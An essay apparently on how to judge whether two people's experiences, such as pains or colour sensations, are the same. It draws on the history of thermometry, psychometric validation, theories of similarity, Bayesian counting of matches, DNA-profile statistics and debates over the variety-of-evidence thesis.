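In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to reach a temperature halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton thought the mixtures were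 hotter than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of heat, thought they were cooler. They could not settle this by measuring the mixtures without a thermometer they already knew to be accurate.

In 1847 the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published results from a test that avoided this dispute. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which he called comparability, rather than which type was correct. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and heated them to about 340°C, and the largest difference between their readings was about 0.3°C.

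The test needs hardly any theory of heat. It assumes that a real physical property can have only one value in a given situation, so two thermometers that disagree can't both be right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but had not proved it correct.

Regnault even used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, in the better instrument he built. They measured the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes, which held so little air that an error there could hardly affect the result. Besides, he was testing whether the final readings agreed.

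Others connected the air thermometer to different kinds of instruments. According to the NYU notes, Claude Pouillet had measured the freezing point of mercury in 1837 with a thermocouple, a device that turns temperature differences into an electric current. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. Later, William Thomson used thermodynamics to define a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, he and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice. So Regnault had chosen a good instrument before he had an outside standard to check it against.

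We could improve measures of experience in the same way. If someone rates the same stimulus differently each time, her scale is a poor instrument, and we can find that out without knowing how the stimulus feels to her. But we can't use Regnault's test to choose between two perfectly consistent instruments that disagree. It also couldn't detect swapped reds and greens, because the swap would leave a person's colour judgements as steady as anyone's.

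### Measures that must also disagree

Psychologists who measure traits such as honesty have had nothing like Thomson's scale to check their tests against, and have relied heavily on agreement between tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that agreement is not enough, because a test score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method. When people rate teachers, those who make a good overall impression may get high marks for everything. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

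Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measurements of the same trait by very different methods should correlate, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits, which is discriminant evidence. In an invented example, the correlations between two methods are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.46 when the trait is the same, and at most 0.22 when the traits differ.

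Real results were much messier. This table comes from a study of people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers, in which the two methods were an interview and a check-list of descriptive words:

| Check-list | Interview: father | Interview: boss | Interview: peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Boss | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 |
| Peers | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** |

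The numbers in bold should be the highest in their rows and columns, and the 0.40 for fathers is. The result for peers is doubtful, because the check-list on peers agreed slightly better with the interview about fathers than with the interview about peers. The two methods showed no agreement on bosses, so they weren't measuring the same attitude.

Most of the agreement among attitudes measured by the interview probably came from the interview itself. A psychologist who used only the interview might have concluded that people have a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64. But attitudes to peers, who have no authority, correlated at 0.65 with attitudes to fathers and 0.76 with attitudes to bosses.

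Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in a 1937 study of hunger and thirst in animals. Measurements of the two drives with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of the same drive, so the wheel barely distinguished hunger from thirst. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with a different apparatus, the obstruction box. If a measure gives the same result for two different states, finding that result in two systems is poor evidence that they are in the same state. This also applies to a scale on which people give the same number to pain and to fatigue.

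Psychologists still use the method and still argue about how to separate traits from methods. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that ordinary correlations mix real differences between people with measurement error. The statistical model closest to the original idea often fails to produce a usable answer, even with simulated data built to fit it. Marsh and colleagues propose correcting the correlations for error first and then formally testing Campbell and Fiske's criteria, which they illustrate with data on 18,047 people. They also treat traits and methods as equally important, because an effect that one researcher wants to remove, such as a tendency to give extreme answers, can be what another wants to study.

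The correlations in even a perfect table only compare how two measures rank a group of people. They can show that an interview and a checklist both pick up hostility to fathers, but not that two people with the same score feel the same hostility.

### What the physical cases had

The chemists of 1895 could point the same kind of instrument at the Sun and at a tube of gas. They also had a rule that each element has its own spectrum, and had tested it on dozens of elements they could identify in other ways. Physicists now define an element by the number of protons in its atoms, and atomic theory explains the positions of its spectral lines. Gamez says in *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness* that physicists and chemists can state exactly what it means for an object to contain carbon, and have instruments that reliably detect it. Regnault had much less theory, but he could put two thermometers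 in the same bath.

To compare experiences, we can put two people in the same brain scanner and play them the same note. But the scanner records brain activity, and we have no accepted theory of which features of that activity determine how the note sounds to someone. Gamez invents an equation, ln(r) = 2i, to show what such a theory might look like. Here r is the number of times a certain neuron fires per second, and i is how intense a red light looks to the person. If the neuron fires 7 times a second, the intensity is 0.97, and at 20 times a second it is 1.5. With a theory like that, we could compare two people's experiences of the light by comparing their neurons. But the equation, like any method of inferring experience from brain activity, would rest on people's reports of how intense the light looks.

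It is also hard to run the experiments that would show which features of the brain matter. Ramsay and Travers could heat their gas, absorb it and divide it, and the spectroscope worked just as well afterwards. But Gamez argues that if we replaced part of someone's brain with a chip, we could no longer assume that her reports reflected her experience. If she said that everything looked the same, we wouldn't know whether to believe her.

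## Which aspects count and how closely they must match

When chemists in 1895 compared the Sun with a tube of gas, they could ignore the Sun's size and heat because they already knew that spectral lines identify an element. Nobody has a tested rule like that for experiences. Without one, the number of matches between two people depends entirely on which observations we list, and if we list everything, any two things match equally well.

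### Why a bare count means nothing

Suppose the world contains only you, your neighbour and a kettle. Every property picks out a class, which consists of the things that have it. If we let every class count as a property, there are eight:

| Things that have the property | Do you and your neighbour share it? | Do you and the kettle share it? | Do your neighbour and the kettle share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
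| None | No | No | No |
| You | No | No | No |
| Your neighbour | No | No | No |
| The kettle | No | No | No |
| You and your neighbour | Yes | No | No |
| You and the kettle | No | Yes | No |
| Your neighbour and the kettle | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total shared** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

Each pair shares exactly two of the eight properties, so you have as much in common with the kettle as with your neighbour. In a world with more things, every pair still shares the same number of properties. To form a class that contains two particular things, you include both and then choose whether to include each of the others. With n things there are 2ⁿ⁻² ways to do this, whichever two you started with. In a world of ten things, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 properties.

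The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He left out the empty class, so he counted seven properties for three things. Satosi Watanabe proved the general result and named it the ugly duckling theorem because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

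Ruling out "being either you or the kettle" because it isn't a real property requires a way to tell which properties are real. Quine (1969) thought that defining similarity by shared properties only replaced the problem of defining similarity with this equally unpromising one.

The result also doesn't depend on treating classes as properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, derives it from ordinary descriptions joined by "and", "or" and "not". A die can land in six ways, and any combination of these gives a description, such as "lands on two or five", so there are 64 descriptions. Throws of two and four share the description "even", which throws of two and five don't, but each pair shares exactly 16 descriptions. This is because for every description that fits both throws in the first pair but not both in the second, another does the reverse.

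Blumson also shows that banning artificial properties is a surprisingly hard way to avoid the problem. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combinations such as "red and square", provided that something is both, but rejected "or" properties. Suppose something is red and square. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", so if "red and square" is a property, "red" is an "or" property and must be rejected. The same reasoning rules out "square". Each thing ends up with at most one property, and no two different things have any in common.

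Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently. Leaving an aspect off the list is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so anyone who counts matches has already chosen weights, perhaps without noticing. The weights could come from the purpose of the comparison, from what causes the resemblances, or from a theory of what experience depends on.

### Weights that suit a purpose

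Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about their bags' destination. So two bags can be alike for the pilot and quite different for their owners.

The psychologist Amos Tversky turned this idea into a formula. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each thing as a set of features and calls his formula the contrast model:

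S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

S(a, b) is the similarity of a to b. A ∩ B is the set of features they share, A − B is the set only a has, and B − A is the set only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features matters. The numbers θ, α and β are the weights on the shared features and on each thing's own features.

Suppose three patients are in pain. Ana has a burning pain in her foot at night, Ben has a burning pain in his back by day, and Carl has an aching pain in his foot at night. If θ is 1, α and β are ½, and every feature counts for 1, then Ana and Ben share one feature and each has two that the other lacks, so their similarity is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Ana and Carl share two features and each has one that the other lacks, so their similarity is 2 − ½ − ½ = 1, which makes Ana's pain more like Carl's than Ben's.

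If a doctor suspects nerve damage and gives "burning" and "aching" a weight of 4, the similarity between Ana and Ben rises to 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, while that between Ana and Carl falls to 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Ana's pain now counts as more like Ben's than Carl's, although nothing about the patients has changed.

Even the wording of a question can change how much weight people give to different features. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% also chose West and East Germany. He proposed that people pay more attention to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference. The two Germanys, which his subjects knew better, had many shared features and many distinctive ones.

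The order of comparison can also affect how similar two things seem. Of 69 people, 66 preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China rather than the reverse, and similarity ratings for 21 pairs of countries were higher when the less prominent country was compared to the prominent one than the other way round. Sameness doesn't depend on order, since if your pain is the same as mine, mine is the same as yours. Anyone who uses the contrast model to argue for sameness should therefore at least set α equal to β.

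Tversky thought that the other items in a set also changed the weights, but the evidence for this is weaker. When people chose which of three countries was most like Austria, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary if the third country was Poland. If it was Norway, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. But Norway may have taken votes from Sweden, because people who thought Austria resembled Scandinavia now had two countries to choose from. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments and found an average effect of 4.75%. When they ruled out vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect.

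The contrast model also needs someone to supply the list of features. *On the similarity of features* argues that we already rely on judgments of similarity when we pick out features. Someone who records that Ana and Ben both have a burning pain, for example, must already have decided that their descriptions mean the same thing.

None of this matters much for choosing a painkiller, because the doctor can find out which features predict that a drug will work. But whether Ana's pain feels like Ben's doesn't seem to depend on what a doctor wants to know.

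### Weights from causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds relies less on anyone's purposes. He proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Robins have red breasts, a certain song and a certain build because they share ancestors, interbreed and develop in the same way. No single property is essential, so a robin without a red breast is still a robin. Nor is a red breast enough to make something a robin, since a painted toy can have one. On this account, an aspect deserves weight to the extent that it is evidence of the mechanism.

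Pain looks like a good candidate for comparison because people who injure themselves usually pull away, protect the injured part, complain, and feel better after a painkiller, and much of this depends on the same nerves and brain regions. An actor can make the same complaints without those nerves and regions being active, while they may be active in a paralysed patient who shows none of the behaviour. A response to a painkiller that the person doesn't know she has received should therefore count for more than a groan.

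Boyd's approach would give better weights than a bare count, but it has limits. Pain has a sensory component and an affective one, which can occur separately, so there may be two clusters rather than one. Someone also has to decide how much of the nervous system belongs to the mechanism. And members of a kind can vary in detail, as people's fingerprints do. So the approach more easily supports the claim that two people are both in pain than the claim that their pains feel exactly alike.

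### Weights from a theory of experience

We could avoid that limit if we knew what makes an experience feel the way it does. We would give weight to that and ignore the rest. But adopting such a theory may settle the question before anyone has looked at the two systems.

If a functionalist counts only the causes and effects of a state, two people who use colours in exactly the same way have the same colour experience, and swapped reds and greens are impossible by definition. If someone else counts only the details of human brain tissue, an octopus can't feel what we feel, however it behaves. Either theorist could report a perfect match or a complete mismatch, but the result would mostly reflect the theory they started with.

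Neurophenomenal structuralism, a more detailed proposal, has a similar problem. It holds that an experience is defined by its relations to other experiences, such as blue being more like purple than like orange, and that relations between brain states mirror these. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that a good fit between the two sets of relations is not enough, because the brain must also use the mirrored relations to produce behaviour. If two patterns of brain activity both mirror someone's colour judgements, but only one affects what she says and does, that is the one to compare with other people's, even if the other fits better.

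Paßler and Doerig's method is a sensible way to exclude accidental resemblances, but they, like Gamez, have to assume that reports and other behaviour normally reflect experience. Their method therefore gives no weight to differences in experience that never affect behaviour, which are the kind that worry someone who suspects that two people's colours are swapped.

Kleiner (2019) argues in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* that more experiments might not remove the problem. Any experiment on consciousness starts with a choice of which organisms to treat as conscious, so its results can't be independent evidence that the choice was right. Kleiner also calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to establish that two subjects both have it. If the exact look of red is non-collatable, researchers can't collect the pairs of matching reds they need to test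 a theory of it. Kleiner thinks relations between experiences are easier to compare, so the theories may be easier to test on those relations.

A theory can still be useful if evidence could show that it is wrong. If it implies that two people see colours alike, but one can distinguish shades that the other can't, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Checking whether a conclusion holds under different theories is also useful. Functionalists and people who emphasise brain tissue will probably agree that a burn hurts both you and your neighbour, because your brains are alike in both function and tissue. They may well disagree about an octopus, in which case any report of a match should include the theory used to decide how much each aspect counts.

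### Comparing at the same grain

After choosing the aspects, we still have to decide how finely to sort them. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state such as hunger can't be a type of brain state, because an octopus can be hungry and its brain is very different from ours. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that arguments like this compare mental states coarsely and brain states finely.

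If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, people and octopuses both have it. But if we define hunger that broadly, we should also be willing to overlook many differences between their brains. If we describe the brains in detail, we should describe the hunger in detail too, and then it may differ between octopuses and people, between two people, and even between one person's breakfast and dinner. Bechtel and Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists don't usually insist on the most detailed description, since they identify corresponding areas in the brains of different people and even different species.

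The same mistake can make two people's pains seem to differ. Suppose Ana and Ben both say "it burns", but scans of their brains differ in many small ways. This doesn't establish that the same feeling has two different physical bases, because a two-word report can't show that the feelings match in detail. It doesn't establish that the feelings differ either, because many of the differences in the scans may have no effect on how anything feels.

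It is less clear how to match the grain of a person's reports to the grain of their brain activity, because the two have no common unit of measurement. A partial solution is to study one person first. If a change in Ana's brain activity regularly accompanies a change in what she reports or can distinguish, then changes of that size matter and can be detected. We can then look for differences of that size between Ana and Ben. This method relies on Ana's reports as a guide to her experience, but it stops researchers from choosing whichever grain produces the result they want.

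### Shades that nobody can tell apart

Counting two experiences as the same whenever the person having them can't tell them apart leads to a contradiction, though the rule seems reasonable. It would let us avoid choosing a grain by always using the finest one available.

Suppose eleven colour samples run from red to orange in steps so small that you can't distinguish any sample from the next, though you can easily distinguish the first from the last. If samples that you can't tell apart always give you the same experience, then the first gives you the same experience as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on. It follows that the first and the last give you the same experience, although they plainly look different. This contradiction arises because being indistinguishable apparently isn't transitive, whereas sameness is, meaning that if a is the same as b and b is the same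 as c, then a is the same as c.

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Goodman proposed a stricter test. Two colours look the same only if they match exactly the same colours. If a third sample matches one but not the other, they look different, even if you can't see any difference when you put them side by side. This relation is transitive, because if a matches the same samples as b, and b matches the same samples as c, then a matches the same samples as c.

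Suppose each sample produces a signal in your visual system that varies randomly from one look to the next, and the average signals from neighbouring samples differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of that variation. If you have to say which of two samples is more orange, you will be right about 56% of the time for neighbours, 71% for samples four steps apart, 76% for samples five steps apart and 92% for the two ends of the series. If telling two samples apart means being right at least 75% of the time, you can't tell the first sample from the second. But the sixth sample matches the second, which is four steps away, and doesn't match the first, which is five steps away. The first two samples therefore look different by Goodman's test.

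The test is only as good as its set of samples. If you had only the first five, each would match all the others, and the test would count them as the same. The test also implies that two colours can look different to you even though you can't detect the difference by looking at them, which some philosophers find hard to accept.

Others doubt that the series is possible if it is about how things look. Delia Graff Fara argued in 2001 that looking the same is transitive, so if the ends look different, at least two neighbours must too, and you have failed to notice. Diana Raffman has suggested that a sample's look may depend on its surroundings. The second sample might look one way beside the first and slightly different beside the third, in which case no single look links the first to the third. Michael Dummett, by contrast, accepted the series in 1975 and concluded that there are no phenomenal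 qualities as philosophers had traditionally understood them.

We can reject the original proposal whether or not Fara is right. If she is right, people sometimes fail to distinguish things that look different to them. If she is wrong, being indistinguishable isn't transitive, so it can't be the same relation as sameness, which is transitive. And if "can't tell apart" means scoring below 75%, the series certainly exists, whatever is true about looks.

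### How much difference to allow

Goodman's test requires one observer who can compare both colours. No one can directly compare their own experience of red with someone else's, so to compare two people's experiences, we have to use ratings or other measurements and decide how large a difference to tolerate.

The tolerance for a match should be at least as wide as the variation in one person's own ratings. If Ana rates the same heat on her arm as 6, 7 and 8 on three occasions, Ben's 7 shouldn't count as a mismatch with her 8, because by that standard Ana wouldn't match herself. The heat might have felt different to her each time, but we can't tell that from her ratings alone. A much larger tolerance would let almost everyone match.

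Any tolerance brings back the problem with the colours. Suppose two ratings match if they are at most one point apart, and Ana says 5, Ben says 6 and Carl says 7. Then Ana matches Ben and Ben matches Carl, but Ana doesn't match Carl. We could instead sort the ratings into fixed bands, such as 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. Matching would then be transitive, but Ben's 6 would match a 10 and not Ana's 5.

Requiring a minimum number of matching aspects has the same defect, even if each match must be exact. Goodman describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. Likewise, any two of three people could match in some aspect without all three matching in any one aspect.

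Matching within some tolerance therefore can't be what makes two experiences the same type. If Ana's pain is the same type as Ben's, and Ben's is the same type as Carl's, then Ana's is the same type as Carl's, even if the numbers Ana and Carl gave differ by more than the tolerance. A match can only be evidence that the types are the same, and that evidence is weaker the more difference we allow.

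Goodman likened the claim that two things are similar to the claim that something moves, which is incomplete until we know what it moves relative to. "Ana and Ben have the same pain" is also incomplete until we know which aspects are being compared, at what grain and with what tolerance. It might mean that both have a burning pain and that their ratings of its intensity from 0 to 10 are within one point of each other. Ben could show that claim to be false by saying his pain aches, or by rating it three points higher than Ana rated hers. But if he said his pain upset him far more than hers upset her, the claim could still be true, because it doesn't mention distress.

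## How many matches are enough: number, accuracy and independence

Suppose we have agreed which aspects of Ana's and Ben's pains to compare, how finely to sort them and how much difference to allow, so that each aspect either matches or doesn't. Two probabilities determine how much a match should raise our confidence that the pains are of the same type. The hit rate is the probability of observing a match if they are of the same type, and the coincidence rate is the probability of observing a match if they are not.

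### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines these rates with what we believed beforehand. Let S be the hypothesis that the experiences are the same, D the hypothesis that they are different, and E the result of comparing one aspect. Then:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E):

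P(S | E) / P(D | E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | D)]

The posterior odds (the odds after the evidence) equal the prior odds (the odds before it) times a likelihood ratio. For a match, this ratio is the hit rate divided by the coincidence rate. For a mismatch, it is (1 − hit rate) / (1 − coincidence rate).

If several aspects are conditionally independent, we can multiply their ratios. Conditional independence means that if we already knew whether the experiences were the same, learning that one aspect matched wouldn't change the probability that another did.

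Suppose we start out sceptical, with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the two pains are the same, and want to finish with odds of 99 to 1. Let each aspect have a hit rate of 0.95 and a coincidence rate of 0.2. These figures are only illustrative. Because ratios multiply, their logarithms add, which lets us work out how much an aspect contributes on average if the pains really are the same:

1. The evidence must multiply the odds by 99 × 1,000 = 99,000, which has a logarithm (to base 10) of 4.996.
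2. A match multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, with a logarithm of 0.677. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, with a logarithm of −1.204.
3. The expected logarithm per aspect is 0.95 × 0.677 − 0.05 × 1.204 = 0.583.
4. Dividing 4.996 by 0.583 gives 8.6, so we need about nine aspects.

With a hit rate of 0.7 and a coincidence rate of 0.5, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.4 and a mismatch by 0.6. The expected logarithm per aspect falls to 0.0357, so we need about 140 aspects. The table shows two more cases.

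| Hit rate | Coincidence rate | A match multiplies the odds by | A mismatch multiplies them by | Aspects needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.053 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 123 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 140 |

The aspects in the third row have the same high hit rate as those in the first two, but most people with different experiences would match on them too. Calling a burn "bad" is probably one such aspect.

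The prior odds matter less than one might expect. If we started with even odds instead of 1 to 1,000, we would still need about four of the good aspects or 56 of the poor ones.

Nine aspects are enough only on average. If all nine match, the odds that the pains are the same are about 1,200 to 1, but a single mismatch lowers them to 16 to 1, which is short of the target. Even if the pains are the same, there is a 37% chance of at least one mismatch in nine. Comparing thirteen aspects would allow for two mismatches and give about a 98% chance of reaching the target.

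With poor aspects, a few missing matches change the odds even more. If the pains are the same, we should expect 98 of 140 poor aspects to match, and 98 matches would bring the odds that they are the same to about 101 to 1. With 93 matches, the odds would be only about 3 to 2, although few people would see much difference between 98 matches and 93.

### Counting matches in DNA

We have to guess both rates for experiences, but forensic scientists can work them out for DNA. A DNA profile records the lengths of repeated stretches of DNA at particular places, called loci. At each locus a person has two versions, one from each parent. If a suspect left the blood at a crime scene, his profile should match it at every locus, so the hit rate is close to 1. The coincidence rate is the probability that someone else would match, and scientists can calculate it from how common each version is.

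The forensic software site DNA-VIEW explains the calculation, which geneticists call the product rule. We multiply the frequencies of the two versions at a locus and double the result if the versions differ, because either parent could have supplied either one. If one version has a frequency of 0.1 and the other 0.2, the probability of having both is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. We then multiply the results for all the loci, which gives about 1 in 7,000 in the site's example.

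*Evaluation of a Custom SNP Panel*, a study of paternity testing, checked this against real people. It compared about 7.8 million pairs drawn from 3,955 people, leaving out known relatives, and looked for pairs who shared at least one version at each of 20 loci, a weaker requirement than having the same profile. The researchers found 33 such pairs. The simplest calculation predicted about 28, and a more cautious one, which allowed for groups within the population that tend to marry among themselves, predicted about 84.

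Even here, the number of matches is a poor measure of the evidence. Laurent, Burgers and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated profiles in *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*. International DNA searches generally require a match at six loci or more. But a match at five loci with rare versions can be stronger evidence than a match at six with common ones, and the probabilities of coincidence for five and six loci overlapped by about half. Counting loci scored 0.887 at separating true matches from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while likelihood ratios scored 0.966.

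The number of comparisons matters too. Laurent and colleagues calculated that a search under the six-locus rule has a 1.15% chance of producing at least one false match in a database of 100,000 profiles, and a 99.7% chance in a database of 50 million. A psychologist who compared Ana with thousands of people and reported only the best match would also risk reporting a false one.

### Why relatives break the calculation

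The product rule assumes that the other person who might have left the blood is a stranger. According to guidelines that Laurent and colleagues cite, the probability of a match on a full profile is about 1 in a trillion for strangers but 1 in 100,000 for full siblings. At each locus, siblings have a one in four chance of inheriting the same two versions from their parents, however rare those versions are.

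The first three columns of this table come from the simulations. For the last column, suppose that, of the people other than the suspect who might have left the blood, one in a thousand is his sibling.

| Loci that match | Chance for a stranger | Chance for a full sibling | If the suspect is innocent, chance that the source is his sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 22 | 16% |
| 4 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 60 | 52% |
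| 6 | 1 in 8.6 million | 1 in 430 | 95% |

A fourth matching locus makes a coincidence about fifteen times less likely if the source is a stranger, but less than three times less likely if it is a sibling. The loci are not conditionally independent, because each match makes it more likely that the source, if it isn't the suspect, is a close relative, and this makes the next match more likely. By the sixth locus, someone who ignored the possibility of a sibling would think the evidence about twenty times stronger than it is.

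Donnelly's *Nonindependence of matches at different loci in DNA profiles* showed that beyond a certain point, testing more loci gives no more information than it would for telling siblings apart. *Realistic matching odds*, a page on the DNA-VIEW software site, gives an example where the odds against a stranger matching are 110 trillion to 1. They fall to about 630 million to 1 if we allow a 1 in 4,096 chance that the source, if not the suspect, is the suspect's brother. The page describes that 1 in 4,096 as arbitrary, but almost the whole answer depends on it and on how often brothers match.

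"The experiences are different" also covers many possibilities. Ben's pain might be nothing like Ana's, or it might be slightly duller. The first few matches rule out the large differences, and after that the coincidence rate depends almost entirely on the small ones. A coincidence rate of 0.2 estimated from people with very different pains would therefore be too low after a few matches. Shared ancestry, which was a reason to expect similar inner states in Sober's argument, makes false matches more likely here.

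### A hundred measures that are worth three

Measurements are also dependent when they share a source of error. Suppose we ask Ana a hundred questions about how much her burn hurts and average the answers. If she tends to choose high numbers, this will push all her answers up, and averaging them won't remove that error.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the case where n measures are equally accurate and the errors in any two of them have the same correlation, ρ. If one measure has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent measures has an error variance of σ²/n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average is therefore as accurate as the average of this many independent measures:

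n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred measures with a correlation of 0.3 count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent measures. Ten count as 2.7 and a thousand as only 3.3, because the formula's value can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05, which a researcher could easily overlook, reduces a hundred measures to the equivalent of about 17 independent ones.

The formula applies to averages of numbers, so it is only a rough guide to counting matches. But it suggests that, in the earlier examples, we would need a correlation below 1/9 to get the equivalent of nine independent measures, and below 1/140 to get the equivalent of 140. Questions on one questionnaire are very unlikely to meet the second requirement. If the aspects are so poor that we need 140 of them, we probably can't find 140 that are independent enough.

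A second measure of pain adds little to the first if their errors are correlated, meaning that both are wrong in the same direction on the same occasions. Agreement alone is no reason to discount them, because two good measures of the same person's pain should agree.

### Whether varied evidence is always better

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the variety-of-evidence thesis can be false. The thesis says that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. It seems obvious, and it implies that we should use measures that have as little as possible in common, as Perrin did with molecules.

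In their model, a hypothesis makes some consequence more likely, and an instrument reports whether the consequence has occurred. A reliable instrument is always right, while an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 50%, and the consequence has a probability of 90% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. The instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second positive report raises it to 80% if it comes from the same instrument, but only to 77% if it comes from a different one.

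This happens because the second report is also evidence about the instrument. A random device that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row. After one positive report, the chance that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 38%, and after two it reaches 76%. If the two reports come from different instruments, each has only a 46% chance of being reliable. In general, when both reports are about the same consequence, repeating the test with the same instrument is better whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than one half. Here r is the chance that the instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a random device gives a positive report.

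Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the idea that unreliable instruments answer at random. Faulty instruments are often biased, like a scale that always reads too high. In his model, an unreliable instrument gives the same answer whatever the truth is, so repeating the test teaches us nothing. With the same numbers as before, the results are:

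| If an unreliable instrument... | Two reports from the same instrument | One report from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| answers at random | 80% | 77% |
| always gives the same answer | 65% | 77% |

Both kinds of fault occur when people report their experiences. A bored person may press buttons at random. We can check for this by asking her the same questions an hour later, and if she gives the same answers, we have good reason to think she was paying attention. But someone who calls every pain a seven will also repeat her answers, so we need a different kind of measure to detect that fault.

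Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then considered a second kind of variety, testing different consequences of the hypothesis rather than using different instruments. Here the thesis can fail even if the instrument is biased rather than random, and even if it is probably reliable. In one example, an instrument has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each consequence occurs in 33% of cases if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%. Two such consequences would seldom occur together even if the hypothesis were true, so two positive reports are evidence that the instrument is biased towards positive reports. The probability of that bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67%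 after the second.

In this model, two instruments with completely independent faults always gave more support than one instrument used twice. The result for partial independence is less clear. Claveau found cases in which making two sources slightly more independent weakened their combined support. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that these cases disappear with a better one.

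That reply doesn't rescue the thesis in general. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, modelled more realistic instruments, where reliable ones sometimes make mistakes and biased ones still respond partly to the truth. The thesis still failed in some cases, though less often. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, found further failures when beliefs are represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

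Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions, which seems right. Because of those exceptions, when comparing experiences we should check whether each measure is repeatable before combining it with others, as Regnault did with thermometers. Once we know people aren't answering at random, shared bias is the greater danger, and repeating the measurements won't remove it.

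### Errors that hide a match

Two people can fail to match because one of them made a mistake. Suppose an aspect is a yes-or-no question. Without mistakes, Ana and Ben would always give the same answer if their pains were the same and opposite answers if they weren't. Now suppose each of them answers wrongly one time in ten, independently of the other. If their pains are the same, their answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The coincidence rate is 0.18. To go from odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 99 to 1, we would need about 12 such questions on average. If each of them answered wrongly three times in ten, we would need about 223.

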